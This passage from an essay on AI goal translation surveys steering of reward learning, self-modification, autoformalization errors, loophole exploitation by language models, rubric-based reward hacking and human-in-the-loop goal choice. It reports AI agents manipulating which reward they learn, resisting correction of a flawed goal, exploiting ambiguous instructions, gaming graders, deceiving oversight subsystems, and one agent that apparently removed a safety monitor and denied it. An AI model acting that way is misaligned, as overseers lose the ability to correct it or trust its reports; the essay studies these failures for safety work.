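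*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) tests a simple version of this kind of steering. An agent on a small grid can ask either parent whether it should become a banker or a doctor. The banker's reward for collecting money is 10, the doctor's reward for collecting a stethoscope is 1, and each step subtracts 0.1. In one test both parents would have said "doctor", and the agent learned never to ask. Its reward therefore stayed an even mix of the two, and it collected the money for a nominal score of 4.9. Under the doctor's reward, the correct one, it scored −0.1.

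In another test, the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". The agent walked to the mother and back before taking the money, and scored 9.5. Going straight to the money would have scored 9.9 by the banker's reward, but that reward fully counted only after the agent heard the mother's answer. Choosing between ontologies could work like choosing which parent to ask, although the experiment involved no change of ontology.

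To rule out steering, Armstrong had proposed a condition called "conservation of expected ethics". The agent may learn that a goal is correct or incorrect, but no action may change, on average, the probability it gives to that goal. A chess example from Armstrong and colleagues shows that this is not enough. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays White or Black, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the reward so that it gains when its own side loses. This switch meets the condition, because White's victory and Black's victory remain equally likely to become the agent's goal. But the agent will make the switch, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Armstrong had also given a stricter version of the condition, which must hold conditional on any fact. It excludes the switch, because once we know which side the agent plays, the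 switch changes which side's victory is its goal.

Causal and adversarial Goodhart effects are also possible. Causal Goodhart occurs when an action raises a measure without raising what the measure stood for. If the similarity score depends on how often healthy patients say they feel well, the agent can raise it by prompting them to say so. Adversarial Goodhart occurs when something intelligently manipulates the measure. The forum post *Mesatranslation and Metatranslation* compares a perverse reading of a goal to an adversarial example, an input chosen to make a model give a wrong output. In the post, an imagined agent that has to maximise diamonds uses all its resources on the least resource-intensive things that its reward model misclassifies as diamonds.

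### Would an agent want an easier goal?

If AI systems tend to preserve their goals, the worry that they will pick easy translations looks misplaced. An agent that wants patients to be healthy seems to have no reason to adopt a goal that would let it neglect them. Stephen Omohundro, an AI researcher, argued in 2008 that intelligent systems will tend to protect their goals, because a system is more likely to achieve a goal if it keeps pursuing it. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) lists goal preservation among the aims that people commonly suggest are useful for almost any other goal.

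In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) worked out when the argument holds. In their example, a chess-playing agent discovers a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible value. What they call a hedonistic agent scores each future situation by the utility function it will have at the time, so running the command is optimal. A realistic agent predicts how its altered self would behave and scores that behaviour by its present utility function. The altered self would have no reason to win at chess, so the realistic agent does not run the command. They proved that a realistic agent whose initial policy is optimal will switch only to policies that act equally well by its original utility function.

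In the hospital example, suppose an agent with the goal "no symptoms reported" would keep only 20 of 100 patients healthy and silence nearly all the others. A hedonistic agent compares how fully each goal would be satisfied, and it chooses the symptom goal because 99% is more than the 60% it expects from the organ goal. A realistic agent chooses the organ goal because it would keep 60 patients healthy instead of 20. So the reply works against treating ease of satisfaction as a reason to choose a translation, provided that designers build the agent to judge by its present goal.

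Some philosophers doubt that rationality alone requires an agent to do this. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Rhyss, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue that an agent that gives up a goal never fails to pursue a goal it has, because it pursues the old goal until the change and no longer has that goal afterwards. In an online discussion with the same title, a critic answered with the example of Marian, who needs two days to paint a wall blue and will lose interest overnight unless she presses a button. The critic held that Marian is irrational at the moment she decides not to press it, since she still wants the wall blue and is giving up a necessary means.

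The critic seems right about an agent whose goal covers the future. But the dispute matters less to a designer than it may appear, because an agent's scoring method determines what it will do. Another participant pointed out that an agent would want to give itself very easy goals if it scored each moment by the values it held at that moment.

The guarantee also weakens for imperfect agents. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) generalises the theorem and finds that agents that optimise only approximately may lose value exponentially over time if they can modify themselves. Agents that optimise perfectly but have slightly wrong knowledge do not deteriorate in this way.

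An ontological crisis causes a more basic problem, because it leaves a realistic agent's present utility function undefined for some of the states the agent has to score. The theorem avoids this problem because Everitt and colleagues define utility over actions and percepts, so their agents, like AIXI, never have an ontological crisis. Everitt and colleagues also note that their result does not stop an agent from tampering with its percepts.

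Many crises will be partial, and in those the reply still partly works. If the hospital's AI can still recognise a patient who is in pain but keeps quiet, that patient is still unhealthy by the AI's old goal. That may be enough to reject "no symptoms reported" as a translation for ordinary wards. But the new model may include states with no old counterpart, such as a patient whom the AI has cooled until every process in the body stops.

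Suppose the old goal gives each outcome a value between 0 and 1, and the AI has two plans. Treating patients normally gets 0.55 from outcomes the old goal covers and has a 5% chance of leading to outcomes it doesn't, so its total is between 0.55 and 0.60. Cooling them gets 0.10 from outcomes the old goal covers and has an 85% chance of leading to the new state, which it doesn't cover, so its total is between 0.10 and 0.95. The old goal can't rank the plans because these ranges overlap. If the translation counts a cooled patient as healthy because no symptoms are reported, cooling gets 0.95 and is the better plan, but if it requires organs to work as before, cooling gets 0.10 and is the worse one. Requiring the translation to preserve the old goal doesn't settle the choice, because the old goal gives the new state no value to preserve.

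The reply concerns only what the agent wants. An agent trying to keep its goal can still choose an overrated translation, because it can select for errors without wanting to. Goal preservation then makes the mistake harder to correct. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic agent will resist its designers if they try to correct a badly specified utility function. Once the agent has adopted "no symptoms reported", it will protect that goal as strongly as it would have protected the right one.

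### Which remedies block what

Fixing the translation rule before the agent runs mainly prevents the agent from steering toward an ontology in which its goal is easy to satisfy. De Blanc's plan is to translate the goal into every ontology in advance. The agent starts with a probability for each ontology and updates it only on evidence, so it never picks an ontology for convenience. A consistent Bayesian agent also cannot expect its own actions to shift these probabilities in a chosen direction. However, the designers have to describe all the ontologies beforehand.

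Armstrong and colleagues give a way to protect a rule that depends on later information. An agent told to maximise the reward that someone *will* write in an envelope can write the reward itself. It gains nothing by doing so if it is told to maximise the reward that someone *would have* written if nobody had switched it on. When they applied this idea to the parents who both say "doctor", the agent went straight to the stethoscope and scored 0.9. A designer could likewise require the translation that the rule would have produced if the agent had never acted. But designers can also fix in advance a rule that accepts any translation scoring above 0.85 and then picks the most attainable. That rule would still favour translations that are easy to satisfy, and fixing it would also fix the measure's errors in place.

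Separating the translator from the planner keeps ease from counting in a translation's favor, because the part that chooses the goal gets no credit for attaining it. The separation has to extend to training. If both parts are rewarded for the final score, the translator will learn to supply easy goals. The planner may also be able to steer the translator. *Embedded Agency* describes a simple agent in which one subsystem forms beliefs and another makes plans, using those beliefs to track its success. It warns that the planning subsystem may fool the other if the planning subsystem becomes much more capable. In the hospital, a planner could decide which patients the translator receives information about.

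The same survey discusses two arrangements that would help. The planner can score plans with its current translation, without predicting the translator's later output. Deceiving the translator then does not in itself raise a plan's score. Designers can also decouple the feedback, so that information about a situation comes from outside it. For instance, the translator could learn what a silent ward is like from doctors elsewhere who later examine its patients.

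Hiding attainability from the translator is a narrower way to stop it from using ease as a criterion, even to break ties. This works less well if ease correlates with something the translator can still observe. In CoinRun, "reach the right-hand end" was probably both simpler than "reach the coin" and easier to satisfy. A translator that prefers simple definitions could keep choosing easy goals without knowing how attainable they were.

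None of these measures prevents a search from selecting errors. Quantilization can limit this by searching less hard, picking at random from the top fraction f of a trusted range of options. If the average error over the whole range is at most c, the expected overestimate is at most c/f. With an average error of 0.02, picking from the top tenth keeps the expected overestimate to at most 0.2. Picking from the top hundredth gives a bound of 2, which is useless for a score that never exceeds 1. *Embedded Agency* adds that an agent has no special reason to keep this restraint when it modifies itself.

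Requiring independent translators to agree reduces the errors directly. Suppose k translators each measure similarity with an independent error as variable as the true similarity, and the agent uses their average. Error then makes up 1/(k + 1) of a candidate's apparent advantage, so using nine translators instead of one reduces it from one half to a tenth. Agreement can also prevent the agent from steering the answer. When Armstrong and colleagues made the two parents always give the same answer, and left the agent unsure what it would be, the agent could gain only a shorter walk by choosing whom to ask.

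However, the translators' errors must be independent. If the correlation between any two translators' errors is 0.5, a third of the apparent advantage is still error, no matter how many translators the designers add. Translators trained on the same medical records would probably share many errors. If those records contain no cooled patients, all the translators could agree that a patient who reports no symptoms is well.

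## What do current AI systems do when they make vague goals exact?

Existing AI systems provide only indirect evidence about goal translation. They restate arguments, theorems and instructions in more exact terms and learn to meet written standards, but the systems in the studies below do not rebuild their own goals after adopting a new ontology. The studies are still useful because researchers could compare the exact version with what people had meant. Some of them measured how often the exact version failed to capture that meaning, whereas the hospital example relied on invented similarity scores.

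### Scoring definitions by the arguments they support

Philosophers often argue with terms they have not defined, such as "necessary being". In *A Computational-Hermeneutic Approach for Conceptual Explicitation*, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019) used automated theorem provers to help define such terms from the arguments that use them. Their method, computational hermeneutics, turns an argument's sentences into logical formulas, adds axioms that link the terms, and tests whether the conclusion follows. They regard the axioms that remain after this testing as explications in Carnap's sense.

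The method compares inferences, because a computer can't compare a formula with a vague thought. It uses two criteria from the philosophers Jaroslav Peregrin and Vladimír Svoboda, reliability and ambitiousness. A formalisation is reliable if no argument that people would reject comes out valid under it. It is more ambitious if more of the arguments that people accept come out valid. For example, one could formalise "all fish live in water" as a single letter, p. That is reliable, but it doesn't support the inference from "this is a fish" to "this lives in water". The formula "for every x, if x is a fish, then x lives in water" does support it, so it is more ambitious.

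A theorem prover looks for a proof of the conclusion, while a model finder looks for a counterexample, which is a small imaginary world where the premises are true and the conclusion is false. The programs also check that the premises are consistent, that the argument needs all of them, and that none simply assumes the conclusion. Even a simple argument needs at least several hundred tests, so it helps that each answer can take milliseconds.

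Reliability is a kind of similarity, and ambitiousness is close to fruitfulness. Counting arguments works better than counting laws, because only arguments that somebody accepts add to the score. People's purposes then affect the score through their verdicts on the arguments, which Fuenmayor and Benzmüller planned to take from databases of arguments labeled correct or incorrect.

The case study was an argument for God's existence by the philosopher E. J. Lowe. Lowe argues, roughly, that some abstract things exist necessarily and depend on something that does not itself depend on anything. A contingent thing, one that might not have existed, cannot explain a necessary thing, so he concludes that some concrete thing exists necessarily. The first formalisation had seven premises. The prover derived some of Lowe's intermediate conclusions from these, but the model finder found a counterexample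 to the main one, with three individuals and two possible worlds. After the seventh series of revisions, four premises and five defining axioms were enough to prove the main conclusion.

The proof relies heavily on one of those axioms. In the printed formulas, the first version has only that if y explains x, then x depends on y. The last version adds the reverse, so y explains x exactly when x depends on y. The proof needs the reverse because Lowe's premise about contingent things mentions only explanation. Without it, the abstract things could depend on something contingent that explained nothing.

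The method encourages this kind of change. It applies the philosopher Donald Davidson's principle of charity by assuming that the argument is valid and discarding formalisations on which it isn't. That is reasonable when interpreting a philosopher, who presumably meant to give a valid argument. But an agent that interpreted its own goal this charitably would look for definitions under which its plans succeed.

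The consistency check was also easy to pass, because it requires only one model in which all the axioms are true. The model finder produced one in which no possible world is accessible from any other. In that model, every statement counts as necessary because there are no accessible worlds in which to check it. The axioms also have richer models.

People still did the most creative work. They wrote the first rough formalisation, thought of new definitions and missing premises, and judged when the result was good enough. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller expected progress in language processing and machine learning to help automate the first two of these tasks. Language models can now draft formal statements, and mathematicians have tested how good the drafts are.

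### When the formal theorem is the wrong theorem

Before a computer can check a proof, someone has to restate the theorem in a formal language such as Lean. Lean's checker then verifies every step, which guarantees that the proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the formal statement means the same as the original. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that proving a weakened version does not by itself settle the intended conjecture.

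The two versions can differ over details that mathematicians seldom mention. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of 7,559 statements in Lean, one of which needed a definition of polynomials whose coefficients are all odd. In Lean, every polynomial has infinitely many coefficients, and those above the highest power are zero, which is even. The first definition required every coefficient to be odd, so no polynomial satisfied it, and any claim about all such polynomials would have been trivially true.

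*MathAtlas* (Patel, Arias and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models preserve meaning when they translate textbook mathematics into Lean, a formal language. Its dataset contains about 52,000 theorems, definitions, proofs, examples and exercises from 103 graduate textbooks. Models wrote formal versions of the definitions and statements, and a result counted as correct if it compiled and an automatic judge found it faithful to the source. The best model got 9.8% of statements right. Kimina 7B's statements compiled more often than the best model's (27% compared with 19%), but only 8% of those that compiled were faithful, so writing well-formed Lean more often did not make it better at preserving meaning.

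The best result for definitions was 16.7%. On about 700 items that depended on the longest chains of earlier definitions, the best score was 2.6%. On 200 examples with human labels, the automatic judge assessed 80% of the definitions and 75% of the statements correctly.

Patel and colleagues tested openly available models, and the strongest systems can do far more. *AIProver* (2026) mentions that Anthropic has completed a formalisation of Fermat's last theorem. It also cites an expert review of a formalisation written by Anthropic's model Claude. The review found that Claude was good at repairing proofs locally but poor at writing definitions, the part of the work closest to explication.

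According to *OEIS Open* (2026), conjectures about integer sequences are relatively low-risk to formalize because they usually involve only whole numbers and elementary operations. In other subjects, much of a theorem's meaning comes from the surrounding text and unstated conventions. Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, therefore match the informal and formal versions phrase by phrase and judge each match under explicit assumptions about the context.

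An unfaithful statement is not always easier than the intended one. In an audit of 100 statements from *Formal Conjectures*, its maintainers found 14 that were unfaithful. Seven had changed slightly in meaning but were at least as hard, four were impossible to prove as written, and only three were weaker than intended.

A search for proofs, however, picks out the weakened statements. Suppose, for illustration, that 3 of 100 conjectures have weakened statements, and that a prover can settle two of those but only one of the other 97. Two of its three successes would then be proofs of the wrong statement. This selects errors in the same way as the similarity scores described earlier, even if the prover has no preference for easy answers. *Formal Conjectures* reports that its maintainers regularly run automated provers on the whole collection, and that inspecting the resulting proofs and disproofs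 mainly reveals faulty statements.

One of these faults was in a draft of problem 918 on a website that catalogues the problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős. The problem is about how many colours the points of an infinite network need if linked points must have different colours. The draft required every part with ℵ₁ points, the smallest uncountable number, to need exactly a countable infinity of colours, when it should have required at most that many. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, found a trivial solution to the draft version.

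The draft had one because its condition is impossible to meet. If countably many colours are enough for ℵ₁ points, some colour must cover ℵ₁ of them. No two of those points are linked, so on their own they need only one colour. The confusion went back to Erdős, who included "at most" in a 1968 paper with András Hajnal but left it out of a 1969 paper.

Problem 728 had a similar gap in its source. It asks for whole numbers a, b and n such that a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)!, where a and b are each more than a small fraction of n, and a + b exceeds n by more than a given multiple of log n. The website set no upper limit on a + b − n, so a = b = n works for any large n, because both products are then n!·n!.

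In January 2026, Kevin Barreto announced that Aristotle, an AI system that works in Lean, had proved one version of Erdős Problem #728. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), it was unclear whether Erdős had intended that version. Aristotle produced another proof two days later, and the paper treats the problem as fully solved. Lean could verify both proofs but not whether they answered the question Erdős meant, which only people could judge.

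A solver may be able to change a question through its answer. Suppose a Lean file asks for the value of 1/2 × 2 without fixing the type of number. If the solver answers with a natural number, Lean uses whole-number division, so 1/2 becomes 0 and the correct answer is 0. If the solver answers with a rational number, the correct answer is 1. *Formal Conjectures* prevents this by fixing the answer's type before anyone attempts the problem.

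Writing the whole statement in advance gives similar protection. When OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, it used the collection's existing statement with only technical changes, so nobody could have worded that statement to suit the proof. The maintainers also encourage contributors to add simple facts that each new definition should satisfy, and these facts make up over a third of the collection. Designers could test a goal in the same way, for example by requiring every translation of "protect fish" to rate a dead fish as worse than a live one, though such tests would catch only the mistakes that somebody had anticipated.

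### Taking "some" to mean one

A prover can settle a weakened statement without recognising that it is weak. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) tested whether language models would take a convenient reading of an instruction when they knew what the user meant. The researchers told each model to keep as many of its objects (such as gold rings) as possible, but also to comply with the user. The user then asked for "some" of them. Giving the user a single ring satisfies the request only on a strained reading, since people who ask for some rings normally want more than one.

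Llama 3.1 70B gave away exactly one object in 318 of 480 trials. Gemini 2.0 Flash also exploited the loophole, and both models did so even when they had 10,000 objects to give. The objects' value, from paper clips to sports cars, made little difference. As a control, the researchers asked each model whether the user wanted one object or more than one. Both always answered correctly, so misunderstanding does not explain their behaviour.

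A second experiment used rules of the form "A and B or C", with no comma to show which terms belong together. The model played a card game in which its reading of the rule determined how many points it received. The researchers presented every case twice and swapped the points for the two readings the second time. On a scale from 0 to 100, a model that always grouped the terms in the same way would score 50, and one that always chose the reading worth more points would score 100. Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploited the ambiguity more than Gemini 2.0 Flash or GPT-4o, but its score was still far below 100. When the rule was unambiguous and following it earned fewer points, Claude still followed it 93% of the time.

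A version about tax law is harder to interpret. Claude and the other large models often chose the reading that gave the lower tax, but most of them also predicted that the government would prefer people to pay less. Some gave the reason that high rates can reduce revenue. The models may therefore not have treated the convenient reading as conflicting with the intended one.

The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. Even then, models that had learned to reason at length from the outputs of DeepSeek R1 generally did not take loopholes. The experiment also gave the models a goal that conflicted with the user's request, so a model that handed over one ring was partly following its instructions. Such a model resembled the temperature agent whose goal of saving electricity survived. The results are less informative about an agent that has to translate its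 only goal.

### Learning to satisfy a written standard

A model can also learn in training to exploit the difference between a written standard and its purpose. Developers can't automatically check whether a medical answer is good, so they often write a rubric, a weighted list of criteria, for each question. A second model grades the answers against the rubric, and the score becomes the reward in training. The rubric serves as an explicatum of "good answer".

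Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on medical and science questions. In some runs the grader was GPT-4o-mini, which is fairly inaccurate, and in others it was the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models from different companies graded the same answers with the same rubrics, but took no part in the training. Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the model had newly satisfied according to its grader. They then calculated the share of these new passes, weighted by importance, that all three panel members rejected:

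| Grader used in training | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, with no upward trend | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

With the weaker grader, the reward kept rising after the panel's scores had levelled off. Models with two and four times as many parameters showed the same pattern in the medical runs. In about a third of the wrongly credited cases, the answer met only some parts of a criterion that had several. Other answers covered the right topic without making the required claim.

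A stronger grader reduced these errors, but it couldn't correct the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues compared medical answers from the original model with answers from the model trained using the stronger grader. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the questions when it judged by the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it judged without one. On seven-point scales, completeness improved by 1.07 points after training, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

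The rubrics may explain why, because about 90% of their weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% rewarded them for being correct or leaving things out. People can list what an answer should mention much more easily than all the ways it could mislead. Making "good answer" exact in this way therefore left out much of what people meant by it, and training improved the part the rubrics covered.

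Mahmoud and colleagues present the link with the rubrics' contents as a correlation. They trained only one model for each setting, and the panel was made up of models, though it agreed with human experts about as well as experts usually agree with one another. The trained model also did not influence its rubric. The study is therefore evidence about optimising for a fixed translation, and it does not show whether a system would choose an easy translation.

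Developers may be able to detect reward hacking during training. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a grader's score as true quality plus bias plus random noise, and defines reward hacking as training that increases the bias. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks the gap between the training grader's scores and those of a stronger grader. A training grader that always scores slightly too high produces a constant gap, so only a widening gap counts as evidence of hacking.

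Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that doesn't require a second grader. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. This difference reached its minimum within 100 training steps of when the panel's score peaked, while the training grader's scores kept rising until about the end of training.

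Other methods are meant to make a rubric harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* randomly removes some criteria at each step, so the model never trains on the same rubric twice. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubric before training begins. Both methods still need people, or a model acting for them, to decide what belongs in the rubric.

### Choosing what "fair" should mean

People face this choice whenever they measure a value such as fairness. *Measuring the right thing* (Buijsman and Veluwenkamp, 2025) describes how they could justify their choice by drawing on conceptual engineering, the deliberate improvement of concepts, which has some of its roots in Carnap's work. They would first ask why the concept is worth having in a given setting and choose the interpretation that best serves that purpose. They would then choose a metric that measures what matters on that interpretation.

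Suppose a bank receives loan applications from 100 people in each of two groups and can predict perfectly who would repay. In the first group 80 would, and in the second 50 would. If the bank approves 70 people from each group, the approval rates are equal, but 20 people in the second group receive loans they wouldn't repay. If it approves exactly those who would repay, nobody defaults, but the approval rates are 80% and 50%. The first policy is fair if fairness means equal approval rates and unfair if it means approving exactly those who would repay, while the reverse is true of the second policy.

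Buijsman and Veluwenkamp discuss an analysis of this case based on the philosopher John Rawls's view that economic inequalities should benefit the worst off. In simulations, loans that people could not repay did by far the most damage to borrowers' finances. The analysis therefore compares how often applicants in each group who are unlikely to repay receive loans, which favours the second policy. For medical diagnosis, the same reasoning might give priority to missed illnesses.

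Insurance shows how a different purpose can change the metric. If people want health insurance to share all risks, a fair system charges everybody the same affordable premium. Most car insurance shares the cost of bad luck only among drivers with similar risks. Insurers can then fairly charge two groups different premiums if their expected damages differ, as long as people who pay the same premium have the same expected damages.

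In both cases, people can judge the metric by something outside it. Before deciding how to measure fairness, they can see that a loan default ruins somebody's finances. An agent translating its only goal cannot judge the translation this way.

The procedure also gives whoever applies it a lot of freedom. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp acknowledge that the loan analysis adopts Rawls's theory because it is influential, without defending it for this purpose. They also mention greenwashing, in which companies publicise the environmental measures they do well on and leave out those they do badly on. They expect choosing between interpretations to remain difficult, and recommend that assessors state which interpretation they chose and why, which would at least make a self-serving choice easier to spot.

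## Would it be safer to let humans choose the translation?

In both the theorem studies and the fairness cases, people outside the formal system could see that an exact version had missed the point. An AI could ask people for the same kind of judgement about its own goal. Suppose the hospital's AI notices that "organs work as before" and "no symptoms reported" both fit everything it has learned about healthy patients. It looks for situations where the two differ, such as a ward where nobody has asked the patients how they feel. It then describes them to the doctors and acts on their answer.

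This proposal has several advantages. The doctors only have to recognise that a silent ward may not be a healthy one, without defining health in the new model's terms. Relying on their purposes also avoids circularity. How easy a translation is to satisfy matters only if the doctors decide that it should.

### Choosing when to ask

Getting answers from humans takes time and money, so an AI has to choose its questions. Armstrong suggests asking when the reward splinters, because that is when the old goal stops determining what to do. A fuller method would also consider how useful an answer would be. If no object in the factory will ever be red and furred, the AI gains nothing by asking whether it should count red objects or smooth ones. A commenter on his proposal compared the AI to a human assistant. Most of us would want an assistant who was torn between two courses of action to ask us for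 help.

Armstrong contrasts this with active inverse reinforcement learning, in which the AI starts out not knowing its reward function and chooses questions to narrow down the possibilities. In his approach, the AI knows its reward but becomes unsure about the features that define it. A learner that began with "red", "smooth" and "cube" as possible rewards would never ask about palladium, because palladium was not on its list. An AI that checks for splintering could ask about it after discovering the metals. Armstrong accepts that one can always redescribe this afterwards as ordinary learning with a longer list, but he thinks this misses the difficulty of deciding what to do about a feature that was not on the list.

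The AI may still fail to notice that it should ask. Holtman warned that measures of uncertainty prevent many kinds of failure but can't be guaranteed to detect every dangerous situation in advance. An agent may also prefer not to ask, like the one that avoided learning it should bake cakes. Designers would therefore need to require the agent to ask rather than leave the choice to it.

### Questions that people may not understand

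A person's answer can mislead an AI that doesn't know which concepts the person was using. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Alice, who wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The only way to the bakery is through a building that she wrongly thinks is locked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who overlooks her mistake concludes that she prefers fast food.

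The usual methods for inferring rewards from behaviour make this error because they assume that people plan with an accurate model of the world. Rane and colleagues instead infer two things together: what the person wants and the simplified model, or construal, that the person plans with. They use an earlier result to limit how much an observer can lose by ignoring the construal. If the observer acts on what it has learned, the loss is at most

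γ·R / (1 − γ)² · d,

where R is the size of the largest possible reward and γ is the discount factor, the weight given to a reward one step later. The last term, d, is the largest total difference between the true and construed probabilities of what a single move will lead to.

The formula shows that small misunderstandings can lead to large losses for an agent that plans far ahead. It is less informative about large misunderstandings. If Alice is certain that an open door is locked, d has its maximum value of 2. For any γ of at least one half, the limit is then at least 2R/(1 − γ), the largest possible loss, so it doesn't rule out any loss.

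The error occurred in the experiments. Rane and colleagues simulated people walking through three mazes to a pink or a yellow goal. Some walkers knew they could pass through light blue notches in the walls, and others treated the notches as solid. In the hardest case, a walker preferred pink but didn't know the notches were passable, so it reached pink in only one of the three mazes. A program that inferred only rewards inferred with high confidence that the walker preferred yellow. The program that also inferred the construal inferred the preference correctly.

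Rane and colleagues then showed the same paths to 100 people. In the hardest case, 70% correctly inferred that the walker preferred pink, compared with 98% or 99% in the other three. People's answers correlated more closely with the program that modelled construals (0.97) than with the one that did not (0.76), although each correlation is based on only four cases. The researchers also gave people a good deal of help by telling them in the instructions that walkers might overlook the notches and would always choose their preferred goal if they thought they could reach it.

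The hospital's AI could misread an answer in the same way. Suppose a doctor chooses "no symptoms reported" because she assumes that nurses will keep asking patients how they feel. If the AI plans to stop the nurses from asking, her answer doesn't cover its plan. An AI that modelled her assumptions could recognise this and ask again. However, the program in the experiment had to consider only one possible misunderstanding, which the researchers had coded by hand. They acknowledge that real settings have countless more features.

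Alice's mistake is also easy to explain to her, because she knows what an unlocked door is. *Concept Alignment*, a follow-up by Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), discusses people who lack the relevant concept altogether. A young child who watches someone pour equal amounts of juice into a tall glass and a short one will believe that the tall glass contains more juice. If an adult asked the child to choose a fair division, the child would answer sincerely, based on the height of the juice. Rane and colleagues argue that people bring their concepts closer together through repeated interaction, and that AI systems will need to do this too. On that view, a single multiple-choice question is a poor way to choose a translation. The AI should let the doctors question it and try out cases, and revise its explanations when they misunderstand.

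People may find no equivalent for some of an AI's concepts, even after a long conversation. In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) imagine an AI that searches medical records, weather data and traffic records to find out why people in a community are dying younger. It finds a crucial factor that fits none of our categories, such as disease or violence. They suggest that people can either build a bridge, by finding a human concept that does a similar job, or integrate the AI's concept into their language.

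Bridging is much like explication. Integration can go wrong if people define a new word, "gloobish", as whatever feature makes the AI's red light flash. Cappelen and Dever point out that such a definition gives people hardly any grasp of the feature itself. If the doctors approved the goal "keep patients gloobish" on that basis, they would be approving whatever the AI happened to mean by it.

*Constituting What Counts* (2026) proposes that people keep control of the basic categories. People decide which lasting things there are, such as patients, and the machine infers the events and processes that involve them, such as recoveries. The paper's reason is that people are accountable for the results, not that machines can't form categories. This division would keep the questions intelligible, but an AI whose own model contained no patients would still have to connect its states to them.

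An AI may also have information that would change people's answer and fail to report it. AI safety researchers call the problem of getting such information out of a model "eliciting latent knowledge". Suppose designers train part of the hospital's AI to answer questions about patients, and reward it when doctors can confirm the answer. That part could learn to report what the AI's model represents, or to predict what the doctors would say. The two rules give the same answers whenever the doctors are right, so training on those cases can't distinguish between them. They give different answers when the doctors are mistaken, which is when the doctors most need the information.

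This is the factory problem again, with "what is true" and "what the doctors believe" in place of "red" and "smooth". Designers could add training cases in which doctors were misled at first but later learned the truth. These cases would penalise an AI for predicting the doctors' first impressions, but they wouldn't help with mistakes that doctors never discover. Current systems are not always truthful even about simpler matters. According to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

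### Questions that people cannot yet answer

Even people who fully understand the options may have no settled preference between them. Armstrong distinguishes preferences that people have but have not expressed in enough detail from preferences that are themselves undefined. Asking people more questions helps with the first kind, but the AI needs another way to resolve the ambiguity in the second, because people have no answer to give until they form one.

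Honour shows how hard it can be to tell which kind one is dealing with. Armstrong expects that most people in an honour culture would have felt strongly that honour was a single, well-defined thing. If an AI had asked Homer whether honour meant reputation or good conduct, he might have answered at once without considering cases where the two conflict. Armstrong also warns against telling Homer to use our concepts instead, because ours will splinter too. He expects this to happen to happiness, which for now goes together with friends, health, a sense of identity and continuous experience. He thinks no fact settles whether someone without continuous experience could be happy, so people will have to choose.

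Wei Dai (2012) argues in *Ontological Crisis in Humans* that people haven't solved the problem for their own values. He imagines a change-collecting robot that crashes when a prankster replaces its everyday model of the world with particle physics. People who learn physics don't crash, but he thinks this is because they never really move their values to the new model. They keep valuing things in terms of themselves, other people and ordinary matter, and use physics only to improve particular predictions, so they never have to decide which movements of particles count as pain.

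He calls this arrangement clever but doubts that it would survive a future in which people exist as many copies or merge into group minds. A commenter raised the case of someone who wants to weigh everyone's views equally once people can be copied. Suppose one resident of a town of 100 makes 200 copies of herself. "One person, one vote" could give the copies 200 extra votes or none, and the long history of using the rule doesn't settle which.

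Wei Dai adds that human values may have no acceptable translation, because people dislike moral arbitrariness and evolution may have put their concepts together too haphazardly for a principled translation to exist. Another commenter replied that the problem is more likely to have too many solutions than none, since many translations would agree with the old values in familiar situations. That seems right if a translation only has to preserve familiar judgements, but choosing among equally good translations would still be arbitrary.

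Asking people can still help in these cases if the AI treats the answer as a decision and not as the discovery of an existing preference. Armstrong notes that some answers are clearly better than others even now. For instance, statues of happy people shouldn't count as happy. He also points out that people need to settle only the questions that arise. The town needn't work out how group minds should vote if none exist. One rough check for an unformed preference would be to ask the same question in several ways. If the doctors' answer changes with the wording, the AI should probably tell them so, and not just record the last answer.

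### Who asks, and whose answer counts

If people's answer depends on how the question is worded, the AI can influence their answer. The hospital's AI could compare its translations only on wards where nurses question everyone daily, so the doctors would see no important difference between them. Without saying anything false, it could also describe one translation as "respecting what patients tell us" and the other as "treating people who feel fine".

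The best safeguard is probably to let somebody else choose the cases. A separate system that gains nothing from either answer could search for situations where the translations differ most. Armstrong suggests a check on misunderstandings that could also help. People say what they think the AI's concept means and collect examples that fit their interpretation. For instance, they might think it recognises pandas by white hair on the body and black hair on the arms. The AI doesn't train on these examples, but it warns people when its concept starts to diverge from their interpretation.

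The AI also needs a concept of the people it is asking. Armstrong describes an AI that learns to tell happy humans from sad ones and ends up replacing humans with humanoid robots. Everyone in its training data was human, so being human made no difference to the reward. An AI that asks for approval could make the same mistake about who approves. It could also misinterpret "approve", since a click on a button indicates informed consent only when nobody is tricked or pressured into clicking.

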